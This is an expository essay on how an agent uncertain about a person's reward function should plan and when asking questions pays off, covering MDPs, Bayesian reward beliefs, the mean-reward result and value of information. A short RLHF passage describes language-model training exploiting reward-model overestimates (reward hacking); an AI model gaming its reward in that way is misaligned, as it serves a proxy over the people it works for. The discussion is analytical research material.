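# The value of information about objectives in sequential decision problems

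## What is being decided, and what is uncertain?

In a sequential decision problem, an agent (a person, a robot or a piece of software) takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. The standard theory takes the agent's objective as given, but in practice an agent often acts for someone else and knows only roughly what that person wants. It can act on its best guess, or it can first learn more by asking a question or watching what the person does. The value of information about objectives is the expected improvement in the agent's later actions from learning more.

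As a small example, an assistant is choosing whether to bring someone coffee, tea or juice. It does not know the person's preferences, but it has narrowed them to two possibilities, each with probability 1/2.

| Drink | Worth under reward 1 | Worth under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 0 |
| Tea | 0 | 10 |
| Juice | 6 | 6 |

Coffee and tea are each the best drink under one reward and worthless under the other. Juice falls in between under both rewards.

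The idea of valuing information before acquiring it comes from decision analysis, the discipline of structured advice on hard choices. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace its emergence in the 1960s to Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and John Pratt at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls teaching the standard problem as a tree of four moves: choose an experiment, see its result, choose an act, learn the truth. The unknown in that problem was a fact about the world. Around 2000, computer scientists treated the decision maker's own preferences as the unknown instead. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, modelled a patient's utility function, the numerical worth of each outcome to that patient, as a random quantity, and chose each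 interview question by its value of information. They applied this to prenatal testing, where the best choice of test depends heavily on the patient's attitude to the risks of a miscarriage and of having a child with Down's syndrome. Inverse reinforcement learning came from robotics and machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour.

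### Acting over time

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions A. Transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. "Markov" means that the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the present state and action.

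A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Its value is the expected total reward of following it. Many authors discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away γ² times as much:

V(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ is the first action, and E is the average over all random outcomes. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) uses this discounted form over infinitely many steps. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting (γ = 1).

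The same value can be written in a second way that matters a good deal when the reward is unknown. The occupancy measure x(s, a) of a policy is the expected (discounted) number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Multiplying each of these counts by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives the value:

V(π, r) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Suppose a coffee machine works with probability 0.8 at each press of the button, and the assistant presses until it works and then hands over the cup. Without discounting, the expected number of presses is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the expected number of cups is 1. If each press has a reward of −1 and a cup of coffee has a reward of 10, the policy has a value of 10 − 1.25 = 8.75. With γ = 0.9, the discounted counts fall to about 1.22 presses and 0.88 cups, and the value falls to about 7.56. If the person turns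 out to dislike coffee, the value changes but the counts stay the same, because they depend only on the machine and the policy.

Not every table of counts is possible. The agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there, so for every state s′ the counts must satisfy

Σₐ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) T(s, a, s′),

where start(s′) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. With this constraint, and the requirement that no count be negative, choosing a policy becomes a matter of choosing numbers x that make a weighted sum as large as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, and Zhang and colleagues use the undiscounted version to search for good questions.

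Many states often share the features that matter to a person, such as distance travelled or damage done, so Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features. A policy's value is then the sum, over all features, of each feature's weight times the discounted amount of it that the policy collects. An agent that knows the features but not the weights only has to learn one weight per feature, instead of a reward for every state and action.

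### Three things an agent may not know

The assistant with the coffee machine does not know whether the next press will work. The MDP already includes this uncertainty about what will happen in its transition probabilities. The agent averages over the possible outcomes when it plans, and usually sees afterward which one occurred.

The agent may also be uncertain which state it is in. The milk may have gone off without the carton looking any different. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives clues about the state and keeps a probability for each state it might be in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the technique from operations research into artificial intelligence.

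An assistant can be uncertain about the reward function even when it knows exactly how the machine behaves and what is in the carton. For example, it may not know whether the person would rather have tea. Getting better at predicting the world does not resolve this uncertainty, and acting may not either. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and can learn from it. In the problems treated here, only the person knows the true reward function, so the assistant learns about the person's taste from bringing coffee only if the person reacts in a way it can see and interpret.

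One can treat the unknown reward as part of the hidden state. The state is then a pair made of the visible situation and the true reward function, and the reward function never changes. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) does this, treating the questioning of a user as a sequential decision problem that weighs effort and time against the quality of the final decision. This creates a continuous range of possible hidden states, which the standard solution methods cannot handle. Keeping the reward separate shows where it behaves differently from other hidden facts. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues assume that everything except the reward is certain, including the transition probabilities.

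### Beliefs about the reward

A belief is the agent's probability distribution over the candidate reward functions. In the drinks example, it consists of two numbers, 1/2 and 1/2. The agent needs a distribution because the evidence rarely singles out one candidate. Ramachandran and Amir describe an expert who keeps choosing an action that leads by chance to one of three states. At least three reward functions explain this behaviour, each with its high reward in a different one of those states. More data of the same sort may not help. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward partly undetermined.

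For the starting belief, or prior, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution when the agent has no idea at all, a distribution concentrated near zero when most states probably do not matter, and one with peaks at both ends when a few states are goals. Chajewska and colleagues draw on the databases of patients' utility functions that medical centres collect, where the spread of preferences among earlier patients can serve as the prior for the next one. Such a prior may suit an unusual patient poorly, and that patient's answers then have to correct it.

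The mean reward is the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by its probability. For the drinks, it is 5 for coffee, 5 for tea and 6 for juice. Under stated conditions, the best policy for the mean reward is also the best under the belief (the averaging result).

When evidence arrives, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. For an answer y and a candidate reward function r,

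P(r | y) = P(y | r) P(r) / Σ P(y | r′) P(r′),

where the sum runs over all candidates r′. Each candidate gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the answer. If all candidates made the answer equally likely, the belief stays where it was.

### Queries and response models

A query is a question to a person about the reward. To learn from the answer, the agent needs a response model, which gives the probability P(y | r) of each answer y when the true reward function is r. The value of a query depends on this model, because the same answer is worth more from someone who answers carefully than from someone who guesses.

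Queries differ in what they present to the person. Zhang and colleagues distinguish questions about single actions, trajectories (short sequences of states and actions) and whole policies. A policy covers every situation that might arise and is usually too large for a person to judge, so in practice robots have asked about trajectories. Decision analysts have long used the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery over a better and a worse one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and two forms of description.

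In a standard gamble, the wording of the question can determine whether the assistant learns anything. Suppose the assistant offers a choice between juice for certain and a lottery that gives the person's favourite drink with probability p and their least favourite otherwise. The person is indifferent at p = 0.6 under either reward function, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. Their answer therefore has the same probability under both, and the assistant learns nothing from it. If the lottery instead gives coffee with probability p and tea otherwise, the person is indifferent at p = 0.6 under reward 1 and at p = 0.4 under reward 2. At p = 0.5, a person who answers without error takes the juice in both cases, so the assistant again learns nothing. At p = 0.7, the same person takes the lottery under reward 1 and the juice under reward 2, so one answer reveals which reward function is correct.

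People also reveal preferences without being asked. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring questions and unprompted behaviour under one response model. Their recipe has two ingredients: the set of options from which the person chose, and a rule that translates each option into something the robot might do. Somebody who switches a robot off could have left it running. Switching off therefore counts as preferring the interrupted trajectory, followed by standing still, to the trajectory that the robot was about to complete. The probability of choosing option c from the set C is

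P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summed over all options c′ in C,

where r(c) is the total reward of the behaviour for which c stands, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random and carries no information. As β grows without limit the person always picks the best option, and each choice simply rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better. Zhang and colleagues work with error-free answers of this kind.

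For demonstrations, Ramachandran and Amir use a similar exponential formula, but they score each action by its long-run value, assuming the expert acts optimally afterwards. Otherwise, an expert who walks away from a small reward towards a larger one would appear to be making a mistake. The weak point of the whole approach is that it depends on knowing which options the person considered. The agent knows these in a comparison but has to guess them for a demonstration or a press of the off switch, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

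### Noisy comparisons

When there are only two options, A and B, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the most common response model for comparisons:

P(A over B | r) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

For a given β, the probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The person chooses almost at random when the difference is small and makes few errors when it is large. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a person has strong preferences and answers carelessly or has weak preferences and answers carefully.

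The model predates reward learning. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with proposing it in 1929 for chess tournaments, and Bradley and Terry published their version in 1952. In its original form, each item i has a positive "worth" wᵢ, and item i beats item j with probability wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ). Setting w = exp(βr) gives the formula above. Bradley illustrates the model with a taste test of four variations of one product, using 372 judgments. The estimated worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that the first variation would beat the second in about 24 of 140 comparisons. It won 28, and a statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model's overall fit.

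Bradley reports that the model usually fits food and consumer data well. It tends to fail when one item has a characteristic that the others lack. Pooling different people's answers can also mislead. In a small test of roast pork from pigs on three diets, one judge ranked the first diet lowest and the other ranked it highest, but their combined answers showed no clear difference between the diets. An agent that fits a single reward function to such answers may not capture anyone's preferences.

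For the drinks, take β = 0.2 and let the assistant ask whether the person prefers coffee or tea. Under reward 1, coffee is better by 10, so the person says "coffee" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), about 0.88. Under reward 2, that probability is 0.12. Since both reward functions started with probability 1/2, the answer "coffee" raises the probability of reward 1 to 0.88, and "tea" lowers it to 0.12. Asking about coffee and juice changes this probability less, to about 0.75 after "coffee" and 0.29 after "juice", because the differences in reward are smaller. Coffee is better by 4 under reward 1, and juice by 6 under reward 2. The value of either question depends on which drink the assistant would bring after each answer. The expected value of information (EVOI) is the expected gain from hearing an answer before choosing, and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected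 gain from learning the true reward function before choosing.

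## When can uncertainty about the reward be replaced by the average reward?

An assistant that cannot ask questions has to choose a drink using its initial belief. Coffee and tea each have an expected reward of 5 and juice has an expected reward of 6, so the assistant should bring juice, even though juice is not the best drink under either candidate reward function. It would make the same choice if it averaged the two reward functions and treated the average as the known reward.

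For a single choice, it follows from simple arithmetic that an uncertain reward can be replaced by its mean. Ramachandran and Amir showed that this also holds for whole policies in an MDP, with any number of steps and with random outcomes. Under the conditions set out below, the policy with the highest expected value under the belief about the reward is the optimal policy for the mean reward.

### The proof

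Take any policy π, with occupancy measure x. Averaging its value, Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), over the candidates gives

E[V(π, r)] = Σᵣ P(r) Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) r(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) Σᵣ P(r) r(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) r̄(s, a) = V(π, r̄),

where r̄ is the mean reward. The second step only changes the order of addition. It works because the counts x(s, a) are the same for every candidate, since they depend on the policy and the transition probabilities alone. The equation holds for every policy, so ranking policies by expected value and ranking them by their value under the mean reward give the same order.

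The coffee machine is a numerical example. Without discounting, pressing until it works is worth 8.75 under reward 1. Under reward 2 the cup is worth nothing, so the value is −1.25, the cost of the presses. The average of the two values is 3.75. Under the mean reward a cup is worth 5, so the value is 5 − 1.25, which is also 3.75.

Ramachandran and Amir's own proof uses matrices. When the reward r depends only on the state, a policy's values from each starting state are V = (I − γTπ)⁻¹ r, where Tπ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix. For a fixed policy, (I − γTπ)⁻¹ doesn't depend on r, so the value is linear in the reward.

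*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to continuous state spaces and to any probability distribution over reward functions. It requires bounded rewards, and either a discount factor below 1 or a fixed number of steps after which all rewards are zero, because changing the order of averaging can change the answer when a sum has infinitely many terms.

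### The conditions

The proof relies on four assumptions about the problem:

- No evidence about the reward arrives while the agent is acting. An agent that expects evidence can plan to act differently after different answers. Its counts then vary with the true reward, and the second step of the proof fails.
- The agent knows the transition probabilities, or its uncertainty about them is independent of its uncertainty about the reward. With unknown transitions, the proof has to average a product of two uncertain quantities, the counts and the rewards. Independence allows the agent to average each of them separately.
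- The goal is the highest expected value, and not, for example, the best worst case.
- All candidates measure reward on the same scale. If someone tripled every number under reward 2, the person's preferences under that candidate would be the same as before, but the mean would now favour tea. Boutilier notes that decisions based on an average over utility functions are sensitive in this way to how one represents them.

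The first condition often holds in one stage of a problem but not in another. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a human and a robot who share a reward function that only the human knows. In one version, they take turns acting during a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in a deployment phase. Once the robot is alone, its best policy maximises the mean reward under the belief it has reached by then, but the learning phase needs a separate analysis.

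On the third condition, Ramachandran and Amir's theorem is too general as printed. They measure a policy's loss by taking a norm (a measure of overall size) of the list of its shortfalls from the optimal value in every state. The theorem states that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss for every norm in a standard family. This is true if the norm adds up the shortfalls, but it can be false for the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

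As a counterexample, suppose there are two states with one decision in each, and two equally likely rewards. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward has shortfalls of 10 and 0 under reward 1, and 0 and 10 under reward 2. Another policy has no shortfall under reward 1, and shortfalls of 11 and 10 under reward 2. The first policy is better because its expected sum of shortfalls is 10, compared with 10.5 for the second. But the second looks better when measured by expected Euclidean length, which is about 7.4, compared with 10 for the first. The first policy has the greater expected length because its shortfalls are spread over both rewards, but an agent that cares about expected value is indifferent to how they are spread.

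### The mean and the most probable reward

Planning for the mean reward is different from guessing which candidate is correct and planning for that one. Suppose the assistant gives reward 1 a probability of 0.55. If it planned for reward 1 alone, it would bring coffee. The mean reward is 5.5 for coffee, 4.5 for tea and 6 for juice, so it should still bring juice. Coffee is the better choice only when the probability of reward 1 exceeds 0.6. An agent that always plans for the most probable candidate would never bring juice, whatever its belief, because juice is not the best choice under any candidate.

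Another reason Ramachandran and Amir recommend the mean reward over the most probable one is that the belief about the reward in these problems typically has several separate peaks, and the highest may represent the rest poorly.

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using the most probable reward given the evidence (the "maximum a posteriori", or MAP, reward) instead of the mean. They object that the mean takes in every possible reward function, including the many that conflict with the expert's behaviour, so the resulting policy can conflict with it too. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, while the other returns to the left end. The expert follows the best policy, which is always to try to move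 right. The learner observes this policy in every state and has to estimate the rewards at the two ends. Planning with the most probable reward reproduces the expert's policy, but planning with the mean reward makes the learner stay at the left end once it is there.

This does not contradict the averaging result, which guarantees the best average over all the rewards the learner considers possible, because the example tests only one particular reward. The choice of prior also favours the most probable estimate. Choi and Kim use bell curves that peak at the true values of 0.1 and 1, but they restrict both rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which moves the means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Before the learner sees any behaviour, its most probable reward is therefore exactly right, while its mean reward makes the two ends almost equally attractive.

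Their experiments are stronger evidence for planning with the most probable reward. Choi and Kim simulated an expert moving around square grids whose regions had unknown rewards, and compared the most probable reward with the mean reward under the same prior and response model. When the prior matched the distribution that had generated the rewards, planning for the most probable reward lost less value in all four comparisons. The difference was large in the smallest problem (a loss of 0.16 against 2.21) and small in the others. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward did better in three of the four. In a simulated car race, an expert who liked speed took about 20 steps to reach the goal. The policy from the most probable reward took 25, and the policy from the mean reward took 33 because the mean reward overvalued driving fast along the track.

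If both the prior and the response model are correct, the exact mean reward cannot do worse on average, so the grid results must have another explanation. Choi and Kim had to estimate the mean by random sampling, which took much longer to converge than their search for the most probable reward. The response model also allowed for mistakes that the simulated expert, who followed an optimal policy, never made. Chance may have contributed too, since each problem had only ten sets of training data. The experiments give reason to doubt that a learner can always compute a good mean, but they don't contradict the theorem.

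Researchers still plan for the expected reward. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the learner finds the optimal policy for the expected reward under its current belief. The expert sometimes picks inferior actions, so a learner that knows enough about the reward can outperform the expert, and its departures from the expert's behaviour are not necessarily faults.

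### Pipelines that fit one reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method for fitting language models to people's preferences, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly on it. The averaging result allows an agent to plan with a single reward function only if that function is the mean under its belief. Developers usually look for the reward model that makes the observed comparisons most probable. With a uniform prior, this is the most probable reward, which is not necessarily the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a single model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula also gives no indication of how uncertain its scores are.

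Schwarzer and colleagues use a different training method that does lead to the mean. They train a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, to minimise its squared error. If the same behaviour is compatible with several rewards, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average. They prove that the model converges to the mean reward as the data grow, provided that it is flexible enough to represent this mean and that the labelled states include every state the agent might reach. Plans made with the model then approach the highest possible expected value. The method needs training tasks whose true rewards are already known, which a set of human comparisons does not supply.

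The difference matters because optimization favors high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons used to fit it and still lead to bad policies. Training moves the language model towards high-scoring responses, and some of these score highly only because the reward model overestimates them. This would not happen systematically with the exact mean reward under a well-founded belief, because the expected true reward of whichever response the optimizer picked would equal its score.

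Developers can approximate the mean reward by training several reward models and averaging their scores. Hahami and colleagues place this average at one end of a family of rules, with the lowest score from any model at the other end and various penalties for disagreement in between. The average is the right choice for someone who cares only about expected value and trusts the models to represent the uncertainty, though that trust may be misplaced. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns against treating the average as the uniquely correct objective, and notes that models trained from different random starting points do not necessarily make different errors. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

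### Uncertainty that nothing can resolve

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an extreme case of the first condition in Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*. A fair quantum coin lands inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy the box. The agent should maximize the utility function U₁ if the coin came up heads and U₂ if it came up tails. If the agent believes it can never find out how the coin landed, it behaves from then on exactly like an agent that is certain its utility function is 0.5 U₁ + 0.5 U₂.

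The same article describes an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if he did not. The agent can look for evidence, and the article concludes that it will be motivated to study political history. That conclusion holds only if the answer could change what the agent should choose. If pie is always worth 9, the agent should eat pie if Oswald shot Kennedy and cake if he did not, so studying history is useful. If the only alternative to cake is worth 5, the agent should eat cake either way and gains nothing by studying.

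In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Michael Cohen points out that an agent acts on the mean of its candidate utility functions if it expects no future observation to change its belief, however uncertain it is. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, therefore has no effect by itself on what the agent does. Cohen uses this to correct the common intuition that an agent unsure of its utility function will act cautiously until it knows more. Cohen suggests that the intuition is about expected information gain, defined as the expected divergence of the agent's later belief from its present one. For a Bayesian agent, this equals the expected reduction in entropy.

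The drinks example supports this argument. An assistant that cannot ask anything brings juice because juice has the highest mean reward, not because the assistant is cautious. If juice were worth 4 under both rewards, the assistant would, with the same belief, bring coffee or tea, even though the drink would have a one-half chance of being worthless. If the assistant can ask the noisy question about coffee and tea from the previous section, the entropy of its belief before asking is still 1 bit, but its expected information gain is about 0.47 bits, and it has a reason to wait for the answer.

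In a reply to the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while there is still something to learn. He said people use the term "utility uncertainty" because it describes the change to the program, which now holds a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. Another reply, from a second copy of the discussion, adds that the agent doesn't need a separate desire to discover its utility function. If it scores each plan by whichever utility function turns out to be true, learning which one is true becomes useful for choosing a plan.

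Cohen and Shah disagreed about how long the learning lasts. Cohen wrote that the expected information gain goes to zero "pretty fast" as the agent follows its policy. Shah objected that the theorem Cohen cited covers only the limit, not the speed. The speed matters because an agent that stops learning early will keep acting on the mean of the remaining candidates. Cohen concluded that the agent should have a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stops learning. Shah thought a weaker standard would often be enough, since a household robot can be useful without finding the ideal cleaning schedule.

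### Expected value and regret

Averaging the reward preserves the expected value of every policy but not its regret, the shortfall from what a fully informed agent would have achieved. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent has two actions and never observes anything. The agent receives 1/2 at the first step. After that, one action always yields 1 and the other always yields 0, and the agent cannot learn which is which. Whatever it does, its expected reward at each step is 1/2, for a discounted total of (1/2) · 1/(1 − γ). An informed agent would always take the right action and receive 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the totals are 5 and 9.5, so the expected regret is 4.5.

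Replacing the reward with its expected value makes every action yield 1/2 at every step. The informed agent then also collects 5, so the regret disappears. The agent still knows which action is which, but this knowledge no longer affects its reward.

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, but the value of the best policy is not, because the best policy can change with the reward. Choi and Kim prove that the optimal value is a convex function of the reward, so its average over the candidate rewards is at least as high as its value at the mean reward. In the drinks example, an informed assistant always brings the favourite and achieves 10 under either candidate, while the best drink for the mean reward is worth 6. The difference of 4 is the expected value of perfect information.

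Replacing an uncertain reward with its average does not change the choice of policy. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the fact that the optimal policy for the mean reward also has the lowest expected regret. Expected regret is the expected value achieved by an agent that knows the reward, minus the policy's own expected value, and the first term is the same for every policy. Juice has the highest mean reward of the three drinks, so it also has the lowest expected regret, at 4, compared with 5 for coffee or tea. But an assistant that stored only the mean reward would calculate a regret of zero for juice, and would see no reason to ask a question that could be worth as much as 4.

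## What changes when the agent can learn the reward before it has finished acting?

In the drinks example, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 10 − 6 = 4. In general, it is the expected best value minus the best expected value:

EVPI = Σᵣ P(r) max_π V(π, r) − max_π V(π, r̄)

In the first term, the agent learns the true reward r and then picks the best policy for it. In the second, it has to pick one policy for all the candidate rewards, which by the averaging result is the best policy for the mean reward r̄.

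Most questions give the agent less than the whole truth. The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question q has the same form, but with the answer y in place of the true reward:

EVOI(q) = Σ_y P(y) max_π V(π, r̄_y) − max_π V(π, r̄)

Here P(y) is the probability of answer y under the present belief, and r̄_y is the mean reward after the agent has updated on that answer. Suppose the assistant asks "coffee or tea?" and the answer is right 80% of the time. After "coffee", the mean reward is 8 for coffee, 2 for tea and 6 for juice, so the assistant brings coffee. After "tea", it brings tea, which then also has a mean reward of 8. The EVOI is 8 − 6 = 2. If the answer were right only 60% of the time, the drink named in the answer would be worth 6, the same as juice, so the question would be worth nothing. No question can be worth more than the EVPI, so an agent can reject a question without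 working out the possible answers if asking it would reduce the reward by more than the EVPI.

### When the true reward is worth little

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines the value of reward information in an MDP. Write V*(s, r) for the value of the best policy from state s when the reward function is r. The value of reward information in state s is then

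E[V*(s, r)] − V*(s, r̄),

which is the EVPI of an agent that starts in s. Turner proves that it is never negative, and leaves open the question of when it is small.

Turner also shows that the optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward, so the possible reward functions fall into regions, and within each region a single policy stays optimal. If all the candidates lie in the same region, the agent gains nothing by learning which is true. For example, the assistant may not know whether coffee is worth 7 or 10, but if no other drink is ever worth more than 6, it should bring coffee either way.

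The value is also small when the candidate rewards are close together. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, prove that if two reward functions differ by at most ε for every state and action, their optimal values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). So if every candidate lies within ε of the mean reward, the value of reward information is at most ε/(1 − γ). The drinks example has only one step, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 1. Each candidate lies within 5 of the mean, so the bound is 5, and the true value is 4. The bound is much weaker over long periods, because a small disagreement about the reward can matter again at every step. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100.

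Finally, the value of information shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the assistant gives reward 1 a probability p of at least 0.6, it brings coffee, which is worth 10p on average. Perfect information would then add 10(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p = 0.95.

### Two doors

So far, the agent has received the information before its first action or not at all. An agent that acts over time may be able to get the information through its actions. Suppose the assistant has to choose between two doors. The first has only juice behind it. Opening the second reduces the total reward by 1 and leads to a hall where the assistant will overhear what the person prefers, and can then pick up coffee or tea. There is no discounting.

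| Plan | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice door | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hall, then coffee | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Hall, then tea | −1 | 9 | 4 |
| Hall, then whichever drink the person prefers | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An assistant that replaces the uncertain reward with its mean compares only the first three plans. Coffee and tea are both worth 5 under the mean reward, so the hall appears to be worth 5 − 1 = 4, and the assistant takes the juice. The hall is actually worth 9, so the assistant loses 3 by planning for the mean reward.

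The proof of the averaging result fails here because it requires the same occupancy counts under every candidate. Under the fourth plan, the assistant picks up coffee once if reward 1 is true and never if reward 2 is true. On average it picks up half a coffee and half a tea, and multiplying these counts by the mean rewards gives 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. But the assistant takes each drink only when that drink is worth 10, so the counts are correlated with the rewards, and averaging the rewards in advance misses this correlation.

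The reliability of the evidence also matters. If the assistant hears correctly with probability p, the hall is worth 10p − 1, and it beats the juice only when p is above 0.7.

At the start, the value of reward information by Turner's definition is 9 − 6 = 3. But an assistant that plans to go through the hall would gain nothing from learning the reward in advance, since it would still lose 1 on the way to the coffee or tea. Turner's definition compares a fully informed agent with one that learns nothing along the way, so it can overstate what advance information is worth to an agent that will learn the reward anyway.

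### Adding the belief to the state

The remedy is to plan over pairs of a state s and a belief b. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) calls the result an information-state MDP, and defines a mean reward for each belief:

r̄_b(s, a) = Σᵣ b(r) r(s, a)

In that paper, the agent observes its rewards and may also be learning the transition probabilities. When the transitions are known and the evidence about the reward comes from a person, the Bellman equation, which defines the best value of each situation in terms of the situations that can follow it, is

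V*(s, b) = max_a [ r̄_b(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) Σ_y P(y | s, a, s′, b) V*(s′, b_y) ].

Here y is what the agent observes after its action (possibly nothing), and b_y is the belief after a Bayesian update on y. The probability of y is the average of the response model's predictions for the candidates, weighted by b.

We can evaluate the two doors by working backward from the hall. If the assistant is certain of reward 1 there, its best action is to take coffee, and if it is certain of reward 2, its best action is to take tea. Either action is worth 10. At the start, the assistant expects to reach each of these beliefs with probability 1/2, so the hall door is worth −1 + ½ · 10 + ½ · 10 = 9.

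The agent still averages over rewards, but only for its next step, using its current belief. This is safe because it must choose that action before it learns more. On average, the news leaves each drink's mean reward unchanged. In the hall, the mean reward for coffee will move from 5 to either 10 or 0, which still averages 5. The gain comes entirely from choosing after the news arrives. If no evidence ever arrives, the belief never changes and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for the mean reward, as the averaging result requires.

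### Questions as actions

Boutilier's model of preference elicitation uses the same idea for a system that questions a user and then makes a single decision. At each step the system either asks a query q, at cost c(q), or makes a decision d, which ends the process. With EU(d, b) for the expected utility of decision d under belief b, the best value is

V*(b) = max { max_d EU(d, b), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_y P(y | q, b) V*(b_y) ] }.

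The agent can either stop and decide, or ask a question and continue. The value of a question therefore includes the value of the questions it makes possible. A myopic rule leaves this out because it values each question as if it were the last.

Boutilier gives an example in which the omission leads to a worse outcome. Six outcomes form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, each worth between 0.9 and 1, and the other four are worth at most 0.1. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user likes. For each pair, one decision produces one of its two outcomes at random. A seventh decision produces a safe outcome worth between 0.7 and 0.8.

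If we take the midpoint of each range, the safe decision is worth 0.75 and any other decision is worth 0.35. Suppose the system learns for certain that the user likes a particular outcome. Two pairs remain possible, and the decision that matches either one is worth 0.725. If it learns instead that the user does not like that outcome, four pairs remain, and the best of the matching decisions is worth 0.5. The safe decision is still better in both cases, so no single question of this kind has any value, and a system following the myopic rule asks nothing. But two or three questions are enough to identify the pair, and the matching decision is then worth 0.95. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 per question, so three questions subtract 0.06 and improve the decision by 0.20 (ignoring discounting and occasional wrong answers).

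### Why exact planning is out of reach

The Bellman equation over beliefs usually cannot be solved exactly. Even with two candidate rewards, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1. In Boutilier's problem the utility functions also form a continuous range, so the value function has no convenient formula, and standard POMDP methods, which build it from linear pieces, do not work. The queries are continuous too, because the system can set the lottery in a standard gamble at any probability. Each answer splits every component of the belief in two, so a belief that starts with one component can have 2ᵗ after t questions.

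Boutilier therefore approximated the value of each type of query with a quadratic function, fitted in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of fitting took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time, and the fitted values violated the Bellman equation by about 2.5% on average. Choosing a question afterward took hundredths of a second. But the approximation was often too loose, and the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

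The problem remains hard even when the set of candidates is finite. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) study an assistant that sees everything except the goal of the person it is helping. They prove that deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves them all in a reasonable amount of time.

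The proof turns a logical puzzle, a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, into an assistance problem. The person secretly picks one condition as the goal, then the person and the assistant take turns setting variables, with the person choosing at random. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if the person's condition holds at the end. It can be sure of success only if it can satisfy every condition whatever the person chooses, and deciding whether it can is known to be PSPACE-complete.

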